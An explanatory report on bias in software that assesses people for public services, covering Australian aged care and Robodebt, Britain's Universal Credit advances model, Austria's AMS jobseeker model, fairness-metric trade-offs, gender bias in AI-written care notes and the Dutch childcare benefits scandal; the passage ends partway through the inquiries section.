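# Bias in AI systems that assess people for public services, and whether keeping humans in control reduces it

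## How public bodies use AI to assess people

Public bodies decide who gets unemployment benefit, home care, a training place or protection as a refugee, and whom to investigate for fraud. Officials increasingly do this with software that scores people, sorts them into categories or drafts their case records. In some services, the software's result takes effect without anyone looking at the case. Critics argue that such software can repeat or increase disadvantages that people already face, and they most often propose keeping a person in charge of the decision. Whether that helps depends partly on what the software does and partly on how much that person can change the outcome in practice.

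### Social assessment always selects

Social assessment means deciding who qualifies for a public service, how much they get, or whether officials should investigate them. In *Participatory Artificial Intelligence in Public Social Services* (2025), a volume from the nine-country AI FORA project, the sociologist Petra Ahrweiler points out that social assessment inherently discriminates. Money and staff are scarce, so giving a service to people with certain attributes means withholding it from others. A home care scheme, for example, is meant to give more hours to people who cannot wash themselves than to people who can. Because frailty increases with age, the scheme will show a large disparity (a difference between groups in outcomes or error rates) between 85-year-olds and 40-year-olds, but hardly anyone would call it unfair.

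Deciding whether an assessment is biased takes more than finding a gap between groups. It also requires judging which selections lack a justification, which is harder, and the answer varies from country to country. Ahrweiler cites a 2018 survey by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues that found eight considerations behind people's judgements of fairness. Respondents cared whether a piece of information was reliable, relevant and private, whether the person had any control over it, and whether it helped cause the behaviour in question. They also cared whether using it could trap someone in a vicious circle or put a minority at a disadvantage, and whether it merely tracked membership of a group. A perfectly accurate assessment can fail several of these tests. For example, a parent's arrest might help to predict a person's behaviour, but people still consider it unfair to use because the person had no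 control over it.

### Three kinds of tool

An assessment tool is any software that produces a score, category, recommendation or summary for use in a social assessment, so the term covers some very different technologies.

A rule-based system applies rules that people wrote and does not learn from data. Australia's aged care service uses one. When an older person asks for government-funded care, an assessor usually visits them at home and works through the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), which has 13 sections of questions on matters such as health, social support and the home, according to the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *How aged care needs assessments work*. The software converts the answers into scores and applies rules to sort the person into one of eight funding levels, according to *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, from the medical outlet Healthed.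 A separate algorithm decides how urgently the person should get home support. People at the department used data to design the rules, and the department cites more than 200,000 completed assessments that informed their changes to the funding algorithm, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

A predictive model, by contrast, estimates the probability of an outcome from patterns in past cases. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses one to look for fraud in Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot cover their bills before the first payment may ask for an advance. The model uses data from the claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent, and an employee approves or declines high-risk requests, according to the department's public record of the tool, *Universal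 Credit Advances Model*. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, and found the model about three times as effective at identifying fraud as random selection. It was the only machine learning model the department had deployed by October 2025, with four more in development and testing, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025).

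Language models, which generate text, have entered social assessment through note-taking. Dozens of English councils are piloting tools that record a care assessment, transcribe it and summarise it into a standard template (Meers, Leishman and Salter, *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the charity CARE, puts the number of local authorities using AI transcription in social care at 85, citing research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

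Summaries written by AI note-taking tools go into the official record, and later decisions rest on that record, even though the tools don't award care themselves. CARE mentions reports of false warnings of suicidal ideation in such records. According to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*, social workers are enthusiastic about the tools because they save time, but the institute considers current approaches to evaluating them "limited and light-touch". In *Scribe and prejudice*, the institute's Imogen Parker (2026) accepts that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with people, but warns of serious consequences if nobody reviews the output properly.

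Several well-known "AI" cases in welfare involve no machine learning. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic on yearly income to raise unlawful debts against benefit recipients. *The Automated Welfare State*, a 2023 book chapter on Australian social services, calls the scheme a $1.8 billion catastrophe. Another Australian system wrongly froze jobseekers' payments for over two years because nobody had updated it after a change in the law, iTnews reported in *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. The health department also says that the IAT is a rule-based process and not artificial intelligence, according to the trade outlet HelloCare (2025).

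It would count as AI under other definitions. In *Artificial intelligence in public services* (2022), Britain's equality regulator, the EHRC, includes the use of computers to support decision-making or deliver services, which covers almost any computer system. The label matters less than it seems, because a bad rule that software applies to everyone can do as much damage as a bad prediction, and an applicant who receives a wrong decision cannot tell which of the two produced it.

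### Where a tool enters the process

The first point in an assessment is recording, when somebody turns a conversation into data or notes. The next is triage, which decides who gets seen first and by whom. The order of the queue is a serious matter in itself when many people face long waits. *Aged care single assessment system*, a notice from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), reports that about 113,150 Australians were waiting for an aged care assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days.

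Eligibility and the amount of support are separate decisions, but one tool can handle both. The agency that runs Australia's disability insurance scheme proposed to score applicants' impairments, use the scores to decide who could join, and generate each participant's budget from one of 400 templates. It shelved the plan in July 2021 after critics called it "robo-planning", as *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) recounts.

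Fraud checks can come before payment, as with the British advances, or long afterwards. Review comes last, when someone asks for a second look, and the reviewer may still depend on software. Australian officials who reconsider benefit debts work from dense, acronym-filled print-outs of the original calculation, and often have too little time to spot a typing error.

These stages build on one another, so an early mistake is hard to see later. If a summary is wrong, an official can weigh it carefully and still make the wrong decision.

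### Two errors that change places

A tool that flags people can make two kinds of error. A false positive is someone it wrongly flags, and a false negative is someone it should have flagged but did not.

Suppose 10,000 people ask for an advance and 200 of the requests are fraudulent. A model flags 500 requests, and 100 of those turn out to be fraudulent. That is one in five, compared with one in fifty for requests picked at random, so the model is ten times better than chance. It also flags 400 honest people and misses 100 fraudulent requests. Officials could lower the threshold for a flag to catch more fraud, but they would flag more honest people too. Without better information, they can generally reduce one type of error only by accepting more of the other.

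Missing a fraudulent claim costs the taxpayer money, while wrongly flagging a genuine one delays the claimant's payment and may mean they have to find more documents. For British advances, the median delay is one day when an employee goes on to approve the request, which is short, but these claimants are asking for help with bills. In 2024–25, the model was 2.8 times as likely to flag a request from someone aged 55 to 65 as one from someone aged 35 to 44, according to the fairness assessment in the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). Its flags on the older group were only 0.58 times as likely to be right, counting a flag as right if an employee refused the payment.

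In a needs assessment, a flag means that the person needs help, so a false negative, rather than a false positive, harms them by leaving them without care. A false positive gives care to someone who could have managed without it, which burdens the taxpayer or perhaps the next person in the queue.

With some tools, whether a flag helps or harms a person depends entirely on what officials do next. Employment services in several countries estimate each jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment. *The Automated Welfare State* argues that a high-risk rating is welcome if it leads to voluntary training, but unwelcome if it leads to compulsory and possibly punitive work programmes. One study of the tool used in Flanders found that jobseekers born abroad were 2.6 times as likely to be wrongly rated high-risk. That figure alone is not enough to tell whether the gap favours or harms them.

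### How much a person decides

An automated decision takes effect without a person judging the individual case. In augmented intelligence, a person makes the decision using information from the tool, and can depart from the tool's result. Much of what public bodies use falls between the two. "Human oversight" is a looser term for any arrangement in which people check, correct or stop a tool, either case by case or across the whole system.

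| Arrangement | What people do | What happens to an ordinary case |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decision | Set up the tool | The tool's result takes effect |
| Monitoring totals | Watch error rates and gaps between groups; change or stop the tool | The tool's result takes effect |
| Handling exceptions | Decide the cases that the tool singles out | The tool's result takes effect |
| Approving each case | Sign every result, with little or no power to change it | A person signs the tool's result |
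| Augmented intelligence | Decide every case, using the tool's result as information | A person accepts or replaces the tool's result |

Real systems do not always match their official descriptions. The British department states that its advances model involves no automated decision-making. Only an employee can refuse a request, but the department automatically approves requests that no fraud control flags. Staff therefore review only the flagged requests and a random sample of low-risk ones, included to check for false negatives. Staff are not told the risk score or that the model referred the case, which guards against prejudging the claimant. It also means that the model selects cases for review but gives staff no advice on them, unlike augmented intelligence. Analysts also monitor aggregate results by comparing them across groups once a year.

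The Australian aged care tool shows the opposite mismatch. An official called an assessment delegate formally decides every funding level, but for the applicant the decision is in substance automated. The delegate must follow the method prescribed by the rules, according to an internal email of October 2025 included in the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). EconoTimes reported that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded in October 2026 that the law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's result, even when they judge it clinically inappropriate. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that David Pocock, an independent senator, asked at a Senate hearing what the point of the assessors was.

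Employment services offer clearer examples of augmentation. According to *The Automated Welfare State*, caseworkers in Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia use a profiling tool for help but keep ultimate control, while caseworkers in Australia have little scope to override the equivalent tool.

### One applicant, two arrangements

Irene Walsh is a fictional 81-year-old who lives alone, has arthritis and has begun to forget things. She applies for home care under a scheme much like the Australian one. An assessor sits with her in the kitchen and asks whether she can cook. Mrs Walsh says she cooks every day. The assessor records her answer, and also notices two burnt pans by the sink and a calendar still showing last month.

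Under the automated arrangement, the software adds up the scores, puts Mrs Walsh on level three of eight and sends a letter. The assessor typed the burnt pans into a notes box, but no rule uses those notes. To get more help, Mrs Walsh would have to work out what went wrong and ask for a review, and her failing memory makes that harder. However, a neighbour who gave the same answers would get the same level regardless of the assessor, and the letter probably arrives sooner.

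Under the augmented arrangement, the answers and score are the same, but an official receives level three as a suggestion, along with the assessor's notes. The official reads about the pans, decides that level five fits better and records the reason. Replacing the tool's result in this way is called an override.

In that example, augmentation works well. With forty files to clear by the evening, the same official might accept level three without opening the notes. Another might lower the level because they think Mrs Walsh's daughter ought to do more. And if a language model had written up the visit as "cooks daily, no concerns", the notes would have contained no sign of a problem for either official to find.

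### Who meets these tools

Most people use social services at some point in their lives, but people who are poor, disabled, out of work or newly arrived in a country use them more often and rely on them for more of what they live on. They are therefore more likely to be assessed by an AI tool. Someone with savings, for example, does not need an advance on a benefit, so the model that checks advances for fraud never assesses them. The historical records behind predictive tools can add to this disparity. A fraud detector trained on data that over-represents certain groups is likely to build its risk profiles around low income or an immigrant background, according to the Council of Europe's *Non-Discrimination and Equality*.

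The same people tend to be less able to challenge a decision, which takes time, documents, confidence with officials and some idea of what went wrong. *The Automated Welfare State* reports that external tribunals in Australia corrected only 0.05% of Robodebt errors, and only for people with the resources or social capital to pursue a case. For some people, more than money is at stake. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), on why agencies should be willing to check automated decisions, grew out of a complaint by a man seeking protection visas for himself and his family.

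Claimants also cannot easily show that a tool treats people like them worse. In its fairness assessment, the Department for Work and Pensions could test for only one characteristic protected by British equality law, age, because too few of the claimants the model flagged had answered the optional questions about the others. Neither claimants nor the department therefore have official figures on whether the model singles out people of a certain ethnicity.

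## How an assessment tool comes to disadvantage a group

An assessment tool can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes five ways this can happen, based on a list by the scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst. Designers may choose the wrong thing to predict. They may train the tool on past decisions that were themselves discriminatory, or on records that cover some groups more closely than others. The facts they include may describe one group better than another, and some of those facts may be proxies, which stand in for information such as ethnicity. An organisation can also use a tool to discriminate on purpose. Unintended discrimination is harder to notice because each design decision can look reasonable by itself.

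### Predicting the wrong thing

A predictive model learns from past cases with a recorded outcome, called the label, and it learns to predict only that label. Public bodies often want to know something their files don't contain, such as how much help a person needs. Designers therefore choose a recorded substitute as the label and hope it is close enough.

The best-known example of a label that was not close enough comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for a programme offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied models of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Outside researchers usually see only the results of a commercial model, but this team had the inputs,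 the scores, the label and the patients' later health records.

The sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration by the programme. The hospital asked doctors whether their patients above the 55th percentile would benefit from it.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, with more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. To measure the effect on access, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from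 17.7% to 46.5%.

The disparity came from the designers' choice to train the model to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. However, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. A model that predicted costs accurately would therefore underrate how ill Black patients were.

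The team then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. Switching from cost to chronic conditions made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, with the highest-risk group accounting for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%. That loss matters to an insurer trying to save money, but matters little if the purpose is to help sick people.

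Doctors had the final say over many of these patients, but they corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and the gap between the two figures could easily be chance. Enrolling the people predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2%.

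The study concerned health care, but social services can easily make the same mistake. A model that was trained to predict care needs using the hours of care people received would underestimate the needs of anyone who had trouble getting care. In fraud detection, the usual label is an official's decision. The British check on benefit advances, for example, counts a flag as correct if an employee refused the payment, although a refusal does not prove fraud.

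A model trained with human decisions as labels can also learn the prejudices of the people who made them. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a program that a British medical school built in the 1980s to sort applications, based on its earlier admissions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the selectors had done so.

### Records of the people somebody checked

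Records can be misleading even when every label in them is correct, because officials record outcomes only for the people they check. Suppose a benefits office serves 1,000 claimants born in the country and 1,000 born abroad, and has overpaid 50 people (5%) in each group. Inspectors check a random 10% of the claimants born in the country and a random 30% of those born abroad.

The inspectors find 5 overpayments among the 100 native-born claimants they check, and 15 among the 300 foreign-born claimants. The office then trains a model on these records and treats everyone who wasn't inspected as having no overpayment. The training data therefore contains 5 cases per 1,000 native-born claimants and 15 per 1,000 foreign-born claimants. From this, the model learns that foreign-born claimants are three times as likely to have an overpayment, although the true rate is the same in both groups.

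The office then uses the model to plan 400 new inspections. If it divides them by predicted risk, it again checks 100 native-born and 300 foreign-born claimants. The overpayment rate is still 5% in both groups, so the inspectors again find about 5 cases among the native-born claimants and 15 among the foreign-born, which appears to confirm the model. They have also checked about 285 foreign-born claimants who had not been overpaid, compared with about 95 native-born ones.

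The apparent difference grows further if the office inspects only the group with the highest score. All 400 inspections then go to people born abroad, and inspectors find about 20 more cases. Over the two years the records contain 35 cases among people born abroad and 5 in the other group, so the apparent difference has grown from threefold to sevenfold, even though nobody has become more likely to be overpaid. The office used the model's scores to choose whom to inspect, and the results of those inspections became the data for the next model.

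In this example the office could discover its mistake by dividing the number of cases found by the number of inspections, since 5 in 100 and 15 in 300 are both 5%. This works only because the inspectors chose people at random within each group. If they had picked native-born claimants only after a strong tip-off, and foreign-born claimants on a vague suspicion, the office could no longer tell from the share of successful inspections how common overpayments were. Inspecting a random sample of the whole caseload avoids the problem, although it takes staff away from cases that look more promising.

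The researchers Kristian Lum and William Isaac, cited by Zuiderveen Borgesius, argue that if police concentrate on certain ethnic groups and neighbourhoods, police records will probably over-represent them. A model trained on those records may then predict more crime where police have already concentrated.

### Why deleting ethnicity is not enough

Removing a protected attribute, such as ethnicity, sex or country of birth, before training the model can fail to prevent bias. One reason is that the label may be biased too. The commercial model in Obermeyer and colleagues' study excluded race, but this did not correct the effect of unequal access to care on the label.

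A tool can also disadvantage a group through proxies. Suppose the benefits office deletes country of birth but keeps the claimant's district. Half of its 2,000 claimants live in Riverside, where 800 were born abroad, and half live in Hilltop, where 200 were. If the 20 recorded overpayments follow the pattern described above, 13 come from Riverside and 7 from Hilltop. A model trained on these records will rate Riverside claimants as nearly twice as risky as Hilltop claimants.

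Claimants born abroad still score 44% higher on average than the others, down from three times as high. But if the office concentrates its inspections on Riverside, 80% of the people it inspects will have been born abroad, compared with 75% before the model. The 200 native-born people in Riverside will also get extra checks because of where they live.

A real model uses many more facts than a postcode. Language, household size, type of job and length of residence may each reveal only a little about a person's background, but together they can reveal a lot. The model can use these facts to predict the label without identifying anyone's ethnicity.

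Designers cannot remove every fact linked to a protected attribute, because little information would be left. Difficulty with washing is strongly linked to age, but a care assessment has to cover it because it bears directly on the need the service exists to meet. A postcode, by contrast, may be useful only because it indicates who lives there. Many facts fall between these two cases, and officials cannot decide from statistics alone whether to use them.

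Deleting the attribute can also make the problem harder to find. To compare false positives among ethnic groups, an agency has to know the ethnicity of the people it assessed. It can keep that information for checks without giving it to the model, but many agencies hold too little of it. The British department, for example, could test its advances model only for age bias.

### How Austria's jobseeker model used past disadvantage

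Most public bodies do not publish the details of their models, but Austria's public employment service, the AMS, was open about a model meant to sort jobseekers by their chances of finding work. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) includes an equation from the model with all its coefficients, so readers can see exactly how a disadvantage in the labour market becomes a lower score.

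The equation estimates the probability that a jobseeker will have at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months. It adds up points for the person's characteristics and converts the total, x, into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−x). The starting profile is an Austrian man under 30 with no more than compulsory schooling, no health impairment, steady past employment in services and a home in a favourable region. He has 0.10 points, which gives him a 52% chance.

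Each row of the table shows the effect of changing one thing about him, except the row for care duties. The model counts care duties only for women, so that row combines the deductions for being a woman and for having care duties.

| Change from the starting profile | Points | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 in total | 52% |
| Woman | −0.14 | 49% |
| Woman with care duties | −0.14 and −0.15 | 45% |
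| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 35% |
| Health impairment | −0.67 | 36% |
| In work for less than 75% of the previous four years (roughly) | −0.74 | 35% |
| Completed apprenticeship | +0.28 | 59% |

Past disadvantage can lower a score twice. A woman who has spent time out of work caring for children loses points for her sex, her care duties and her thin employment record. If she otherwise matches the starting profile, her chance falls to 28%. Removing sex and care duties from the model without changing the other coefficients would raise it only to 35%, because her employment record would still count. If the designers then recalculated the model, some of the remaining coefficients would probably change to include part of the removed effect.

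*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reports that the AMS defended these deductions by saying that the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. It also reports that the AMS's president justified ignoring men's care duties by saying the data showed that these had minimal impact on men's job prospects. This defence has some merit. If employers are reluctant to hire women over 50, a model that ignored this would overestimate those women's chances, and an employment service might then offer them less help than they need.

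An accurate forecast of who will find work does not establish who would benefit most from training. The AMS planned to sort people into three groups. People with a short-term chance of finding work above 66% would get less support because they would probably manage without it. The AMS would also give less to people with under a 25% chance of working 180 days in the next two years, and would send them to an outside institution for supervision. Most of the money would go to the people in between. The AMS chose this split because, in its experience, expensive programmes did not significantly improve hiring chances in the top and bottom groups.

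Under these rules, losing points could get a person more support or less. Consider a man who matches the starting profile except that he registered as unemployed in one of the previous four years. That adds 0.65 points, probably because people who have found work again before tend to do so quickly. His chance is 68%, which puts him in the top group. An otherwise identical woman has a 65% chance, which puts her in the middle group, where she gets more support than he does. At the lower cut-off, a similar deduction could move a woman out of the middle group, and she would lose support. The published coefficients are for the short-term estimate, so they cannot be used to work out how many women would have lost support this way. The −0.14 deduction that critics pointed to was real, but they could not tell from it alone whether women would get less help overall.

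Allhutter and colleagues object more broadly that the model treats poor job prospects as characteristics of the jobseeker and leaves out the hiring practices and economic conditions that produce them. An official looking at the score sees a weak candidate, even if the main difficulty is that local employers will not interview anyone over 50.

Short or broken records were another problem. The main model needed four years of continuous social insurance data, which recent immigrants, young people and those returning to work often lacked. Holl and colleagues used separate models for people without this data and called the resulting estimates only "partially valid". Even someone who had worked for ten years in another country could have little work history in the Austrian data.

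The AMS never introduced the model nationwide. It began tests in November 2018, but Austria's data protection authority stopped the project in August 2020. After several appeals, the Federal Administrative Court ruled on 1 September 2025 that the model complied with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, because advisers kept full authority to decide and could override the result. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the ruling as supporting the tool's continued use. But according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the AMS had to delete the data and everything it had developed in 2020, and its head, Johannes Kopf, said that it would not revive the model.

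### Three measures of fairness, and why they conflict

To find out whether a tool treats groups equally, an agency first has to decide what should be equal. Three measures come up most often:

- **Equal flag rates:** the tool flags the same share of each group.
- **Equal error rates:** the tool wrongly flags the same share of people who should not be flagged in each group, and misses the same share of those who should be. These shares are the false positive rate and the miss rate.
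- **Equal precision:** when the tool flags someone, the flag is equally likely to be right whichever group the person belongs to.

Equal flag rates across groups are the easiest fairness standard to check, because the agency does not need to know who had an overpayment or needed care. They are a poor standard when groups have different needs, as age groups do in home care.

A tool generally cannot have both equal error rates and equal precision across two groups if the thing it looks for is more common in one of them, though both sound like minimum requirements. Suppose an agency has 1,000 people in each group, and 10% of Group A and 20% of Group B have an overpayment. The agency's tool has 50% precision and a 40% miss rate in both groups. It then wrongly flags about 7% of the people in Group A who have no overpayment, and 15% of those in Group B.

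| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with an overpayment | 100 | 200 |
| Found by the tool | 60 | 120 |
| Missed by the tool | 40 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | 60 | 120 |
| People without an overpayment | 900 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 15% |

With a miss rate of 40%, the tool finds 60 of the 100 overpayments in Group A and 120 of the 200 in Group B. Its precision is 50%, so half its flags are wrong, and it wrongly flags 60 people in Group A and 120 in Group B. Group B also has fewer people who were not overpaid, so the tool wrongly flags 15% of them (120 of 800), compared with 6.7% in Group A (60 of 900). People who were not overpaid are therefore more than twice as likely to face an investigation if they are in Group B.

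Better programming would not remove the conflict, because it follows from arithmetic. If b is the share of a group with an overpayment, known as the base rate, then:

False positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

When precision and the miss rate are the same for both groups, different base rates must produce different false positive rates. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out this relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a related result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They showed that three conditions cannot all hold unless the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly: a given score means the same probability in both groups, the true cases have the same average score in both groups,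 and the other people assessed also have the same average score in both groups.

An agency can equalise the false positive rates, but the groups will then differ on another measure. It could make the tool flag fewer people in Group B until only 6.7% of honest people there were wrongly flagged. If precision stayed at 50%, the tool would then find 53 of the 200 overpayments and miss 73% of them. Alternatively, with better information about Group B, the tool could reach the same false positive rate and still find 120. Precision there would then be 69%, so the likelihood that a flagged person had been overpaid would depend on their group.

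The false positive rate deserves more weight when a flag leads officials to stop payments, and the miss rate does when a flag leads them to provide care.

The mathematics proves that disparities are unavoidable only if the groups' true base rates differ. In the benefits office with selective inspections, overpayments appeared in the records to be three times as common among people born abroad, but the true rates were equal. The model's unequal false positives came from the selective inspections and were not mathematically necessary.

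A fairness test is also only as reliable as the label it uses. Obermeyer and colleagues found that patients with equal scores from the American health model cost about the same, whatever their race, so the model passed a fairness test based on cost. It failed the same test when they used illness instead. An agency that had tested only against cost, the label it had chosen, would have found almost nothing wrong.

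### Bias in AI-written case notes

Language models can treat groups differently in the summaries they write, even when they don't score anyone. A summary may leave out one person's illness when another's is mentioned, or describe the same difficulty in milder words. Officials who read the summaries then start with different impressions of how much help each person needs.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested this with descriptions of older people's needs that social workers in a London local authority had written between 2010 and 2020. He made a male and a female version of each description that were otherwise identical, so "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "she" became "he". This gave 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men. The people's mean age was 82.5 years.

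The test is based on counterfactual fairness, the idea that the result should stay the same if only the person's protected attribute changes. Rickman removed records involving domestic violence and records where a swap would not have made sense, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. He then had four models summarise both versions of each remaining record at six maximum lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries. Two of the models, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, came out in 2024. Meta's BART and Google's T5, both from 2019, served as a comparison.

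He compared the summaries for tone, subject matter and individual words. He measured tone with other software, and rejected one program after finding that it gave different scores to matching male and female originals. A biased program could have created the difference he was looking for.

Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender differences in tone, themes or words. BART's and T5's showed some, and Gemma's showed the most. In most of these differences, Gemma described men's health problems more directly than women's. It used 15,065 words about physical health in men's summaries and 14,391 in women's, a difference of about 5%. For mental health, the difference was about 8%. "Unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and 18 of the 19 uses of "disabled" referred to men.

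Those averages are modest, but some individual pairs differ widely. In Gemma's summary of one record, an 84-year-old man living alone had a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". In the summary of the female version, the woman was independent "despite her limitations" and able to manage her personal care. In another pair of summaries, the man had been in hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "health complications". A care manager deciding whom to visit first could easily put the man ahead in either case.

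Gemma mostly left things out of women's summaries rather than making things up about men. Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases across all four models in which a summary contained a diagnosis missing from the original. Omissions are harder to spot because a social worker may notice a false diagnosis, but has to remember or reread the full record to notice that a true one is missing.

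Nobody used the study's summaries to allocate hours of care, so it is unknown whether women would have received less. Rickman argues that the wording could influence how urgent a case seems, and that an in-person assessment should reduce this effect but might not remove it. That is plausible, but the effect could be anything from negligible to serious.

The result is also limited because the records came from one authority and had at most 500 words, far fewer than a full case file. Rickman used Llama 3 to clean the texts and swap the genders, so all four models worked from text that Llama 3 had processed, which might have given it an advantage. He checked that the male and female versions matched, and a separate test with about 400 artificial records gave similar results. However, other researchers he cites found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised material from Wikipedia, so a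 model that shows no bias in one task may still show it in another.

Evidence on other models and characteristics is more limited. In *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, to write nursing care plans for an invented heart patient who became angry after a nurse failed to insert a drip. They created 96 profiles by varying the patient's sex, age, income, education and place of residence, and generated 100 plans for each.

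The plans for low-income patients were 10% less likely than those for the comparison group to suggest changes to the patient's surroundings. Plans for older patients were 62% more likely to recommend family support and 33% more likely to cover pain management. Two experienced nurses rated a sample of 500 plans 4.47 out of 5 overall, but rated those for city dwellers as more complete. Bai and colleagues interpret these patterns as bias. Some of the differences by age may be reasonable, since older patients can need different care, but living in a city does not seem to justify a more complete plan after the same incident.

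Neither study tested AI transcription, the use that has spread fastest in English social work. If the software makes more mistakes transcribing people with a strong accent or slurred speech, the summary will be based on a less accurate record of what they said. A test that gives a language model clean written notes cannot detect these mistakes. To find them, councils would have to record different speakers having the same conversation, then compare both the transcript and the final case note with what was said.

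The models in these studies are also old for late 2026, and newer ones may do better or worse. Llama 3 and Gemma came out in the same year and were similar in size but gave very different results, so a model's age or general ability doesn't reliably show how evenly it describes people. Rickman published his code so others could repeat the test on the models they use, and he recommends that regulators require such measurements in long-term care.

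### When one error reaches everyone

Officials make biased decisions too, but not all of them share the same bias. Suppose 100 officials each assess 100 applicants from a minority, and ten habitually place these applicants one funding level too low. Those ten officials harm 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants. If the agency replaces the officials' judgement with a rule containing the same mistake, the rule harms all 10,000.

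A model trained on the officials' past decisions might instead learn the average, which is one tenth of a level too low, and apply that small shortfall to everybody. Rounding the result to a whole level would remove the difference for most applicants, but those close to a boundary would lose a full level. So cut-offs can turn a slight difference in scores into a large difference in treatment, although a tool does not automatically increase the prejudice in its training data. In the Austrian model, three percentage points separated the man in the top group from the otherwise identical woman in the middle one, and the same cut-off would have applied in every employment office in the country.

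The error from a badly chosen label isn't diluted in this way, because it is built into what the tool predicts. The American health model, which predicted cost, underestimated how ill Black patients were across the whole range of scores. Other widely used models also predicted cost, so a patient who changed hospitals might well have had their illness underestimated again.

The same can happen when many councils buy note-taking software built on the same language model. Social workers leave different things out of their notes, so a colleague who visits later may record what the first one missed. If every note passes through a model that tends to understate women's illnesses, the later note is likely to understate them too, and the two notes will appear to confirm each other.

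## What inquiries into deployed systems have found

Inquiries into harmful welfare systems have found different kinds of problems, though press coverage tends to call all such systems biased. Sometimes a regulator or court has found discrimination, meaning an agency treated people worse because of a characteristic such as nationality, without adequate reason. Sometimes analysts have measured a disparity between groups without settling whether it is justified. And some systems have made errors that fell on poor people in general, because only people who needed the benefit were in the system. The distinction matters for the remedy, since closing a gap between groups does not fix a rule that is wrong for everyone.

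### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare benefit. The tax administration pays it in advance, based on their estimates of income and hours of care, and settles the difference later. During the 2010s, the administration used a predictive model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

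The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in July 2020 that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory. It reached the same conclusion about searches for organised fraud in which officials selected people by nationality. In one search, they pulled the records of Ghanaian applicants after a report of fraud involving some Ghanaians. The tax administration argued that it needed to know nationality because a foreign parent's entitlement depends on their right to live in the country. The regulator replied that officials could have checked this with less intrusive information. It fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021.

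This is the clearest finding of discrimination among the five cases. The regulator could see nationality among the model's inputs and in the officials' searches, so it did not need to compare error rates.

Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the staff who reviewed applications received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. They knew that the application was considered suspicious, but had no specific suspicion to confirm or rule out. They could ask for more documents, but they could not tell when a parent's foreign passport had raised the score, so they could not discount its effect.

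A review could ruin a family financially because of how officials applied the law. Suppose a family's childcare cost €12,000 a year, with the benefit covering €10,000 and the parents owing €2,000. If the parents could prove that they had paid only €1,800 of their share, officials could demand the whole €10,000 back. The model affected who faced this all-or-nothing rule, but people had written and applied it, and the country's highest administrative court accepted that reading of the law until October 2019.

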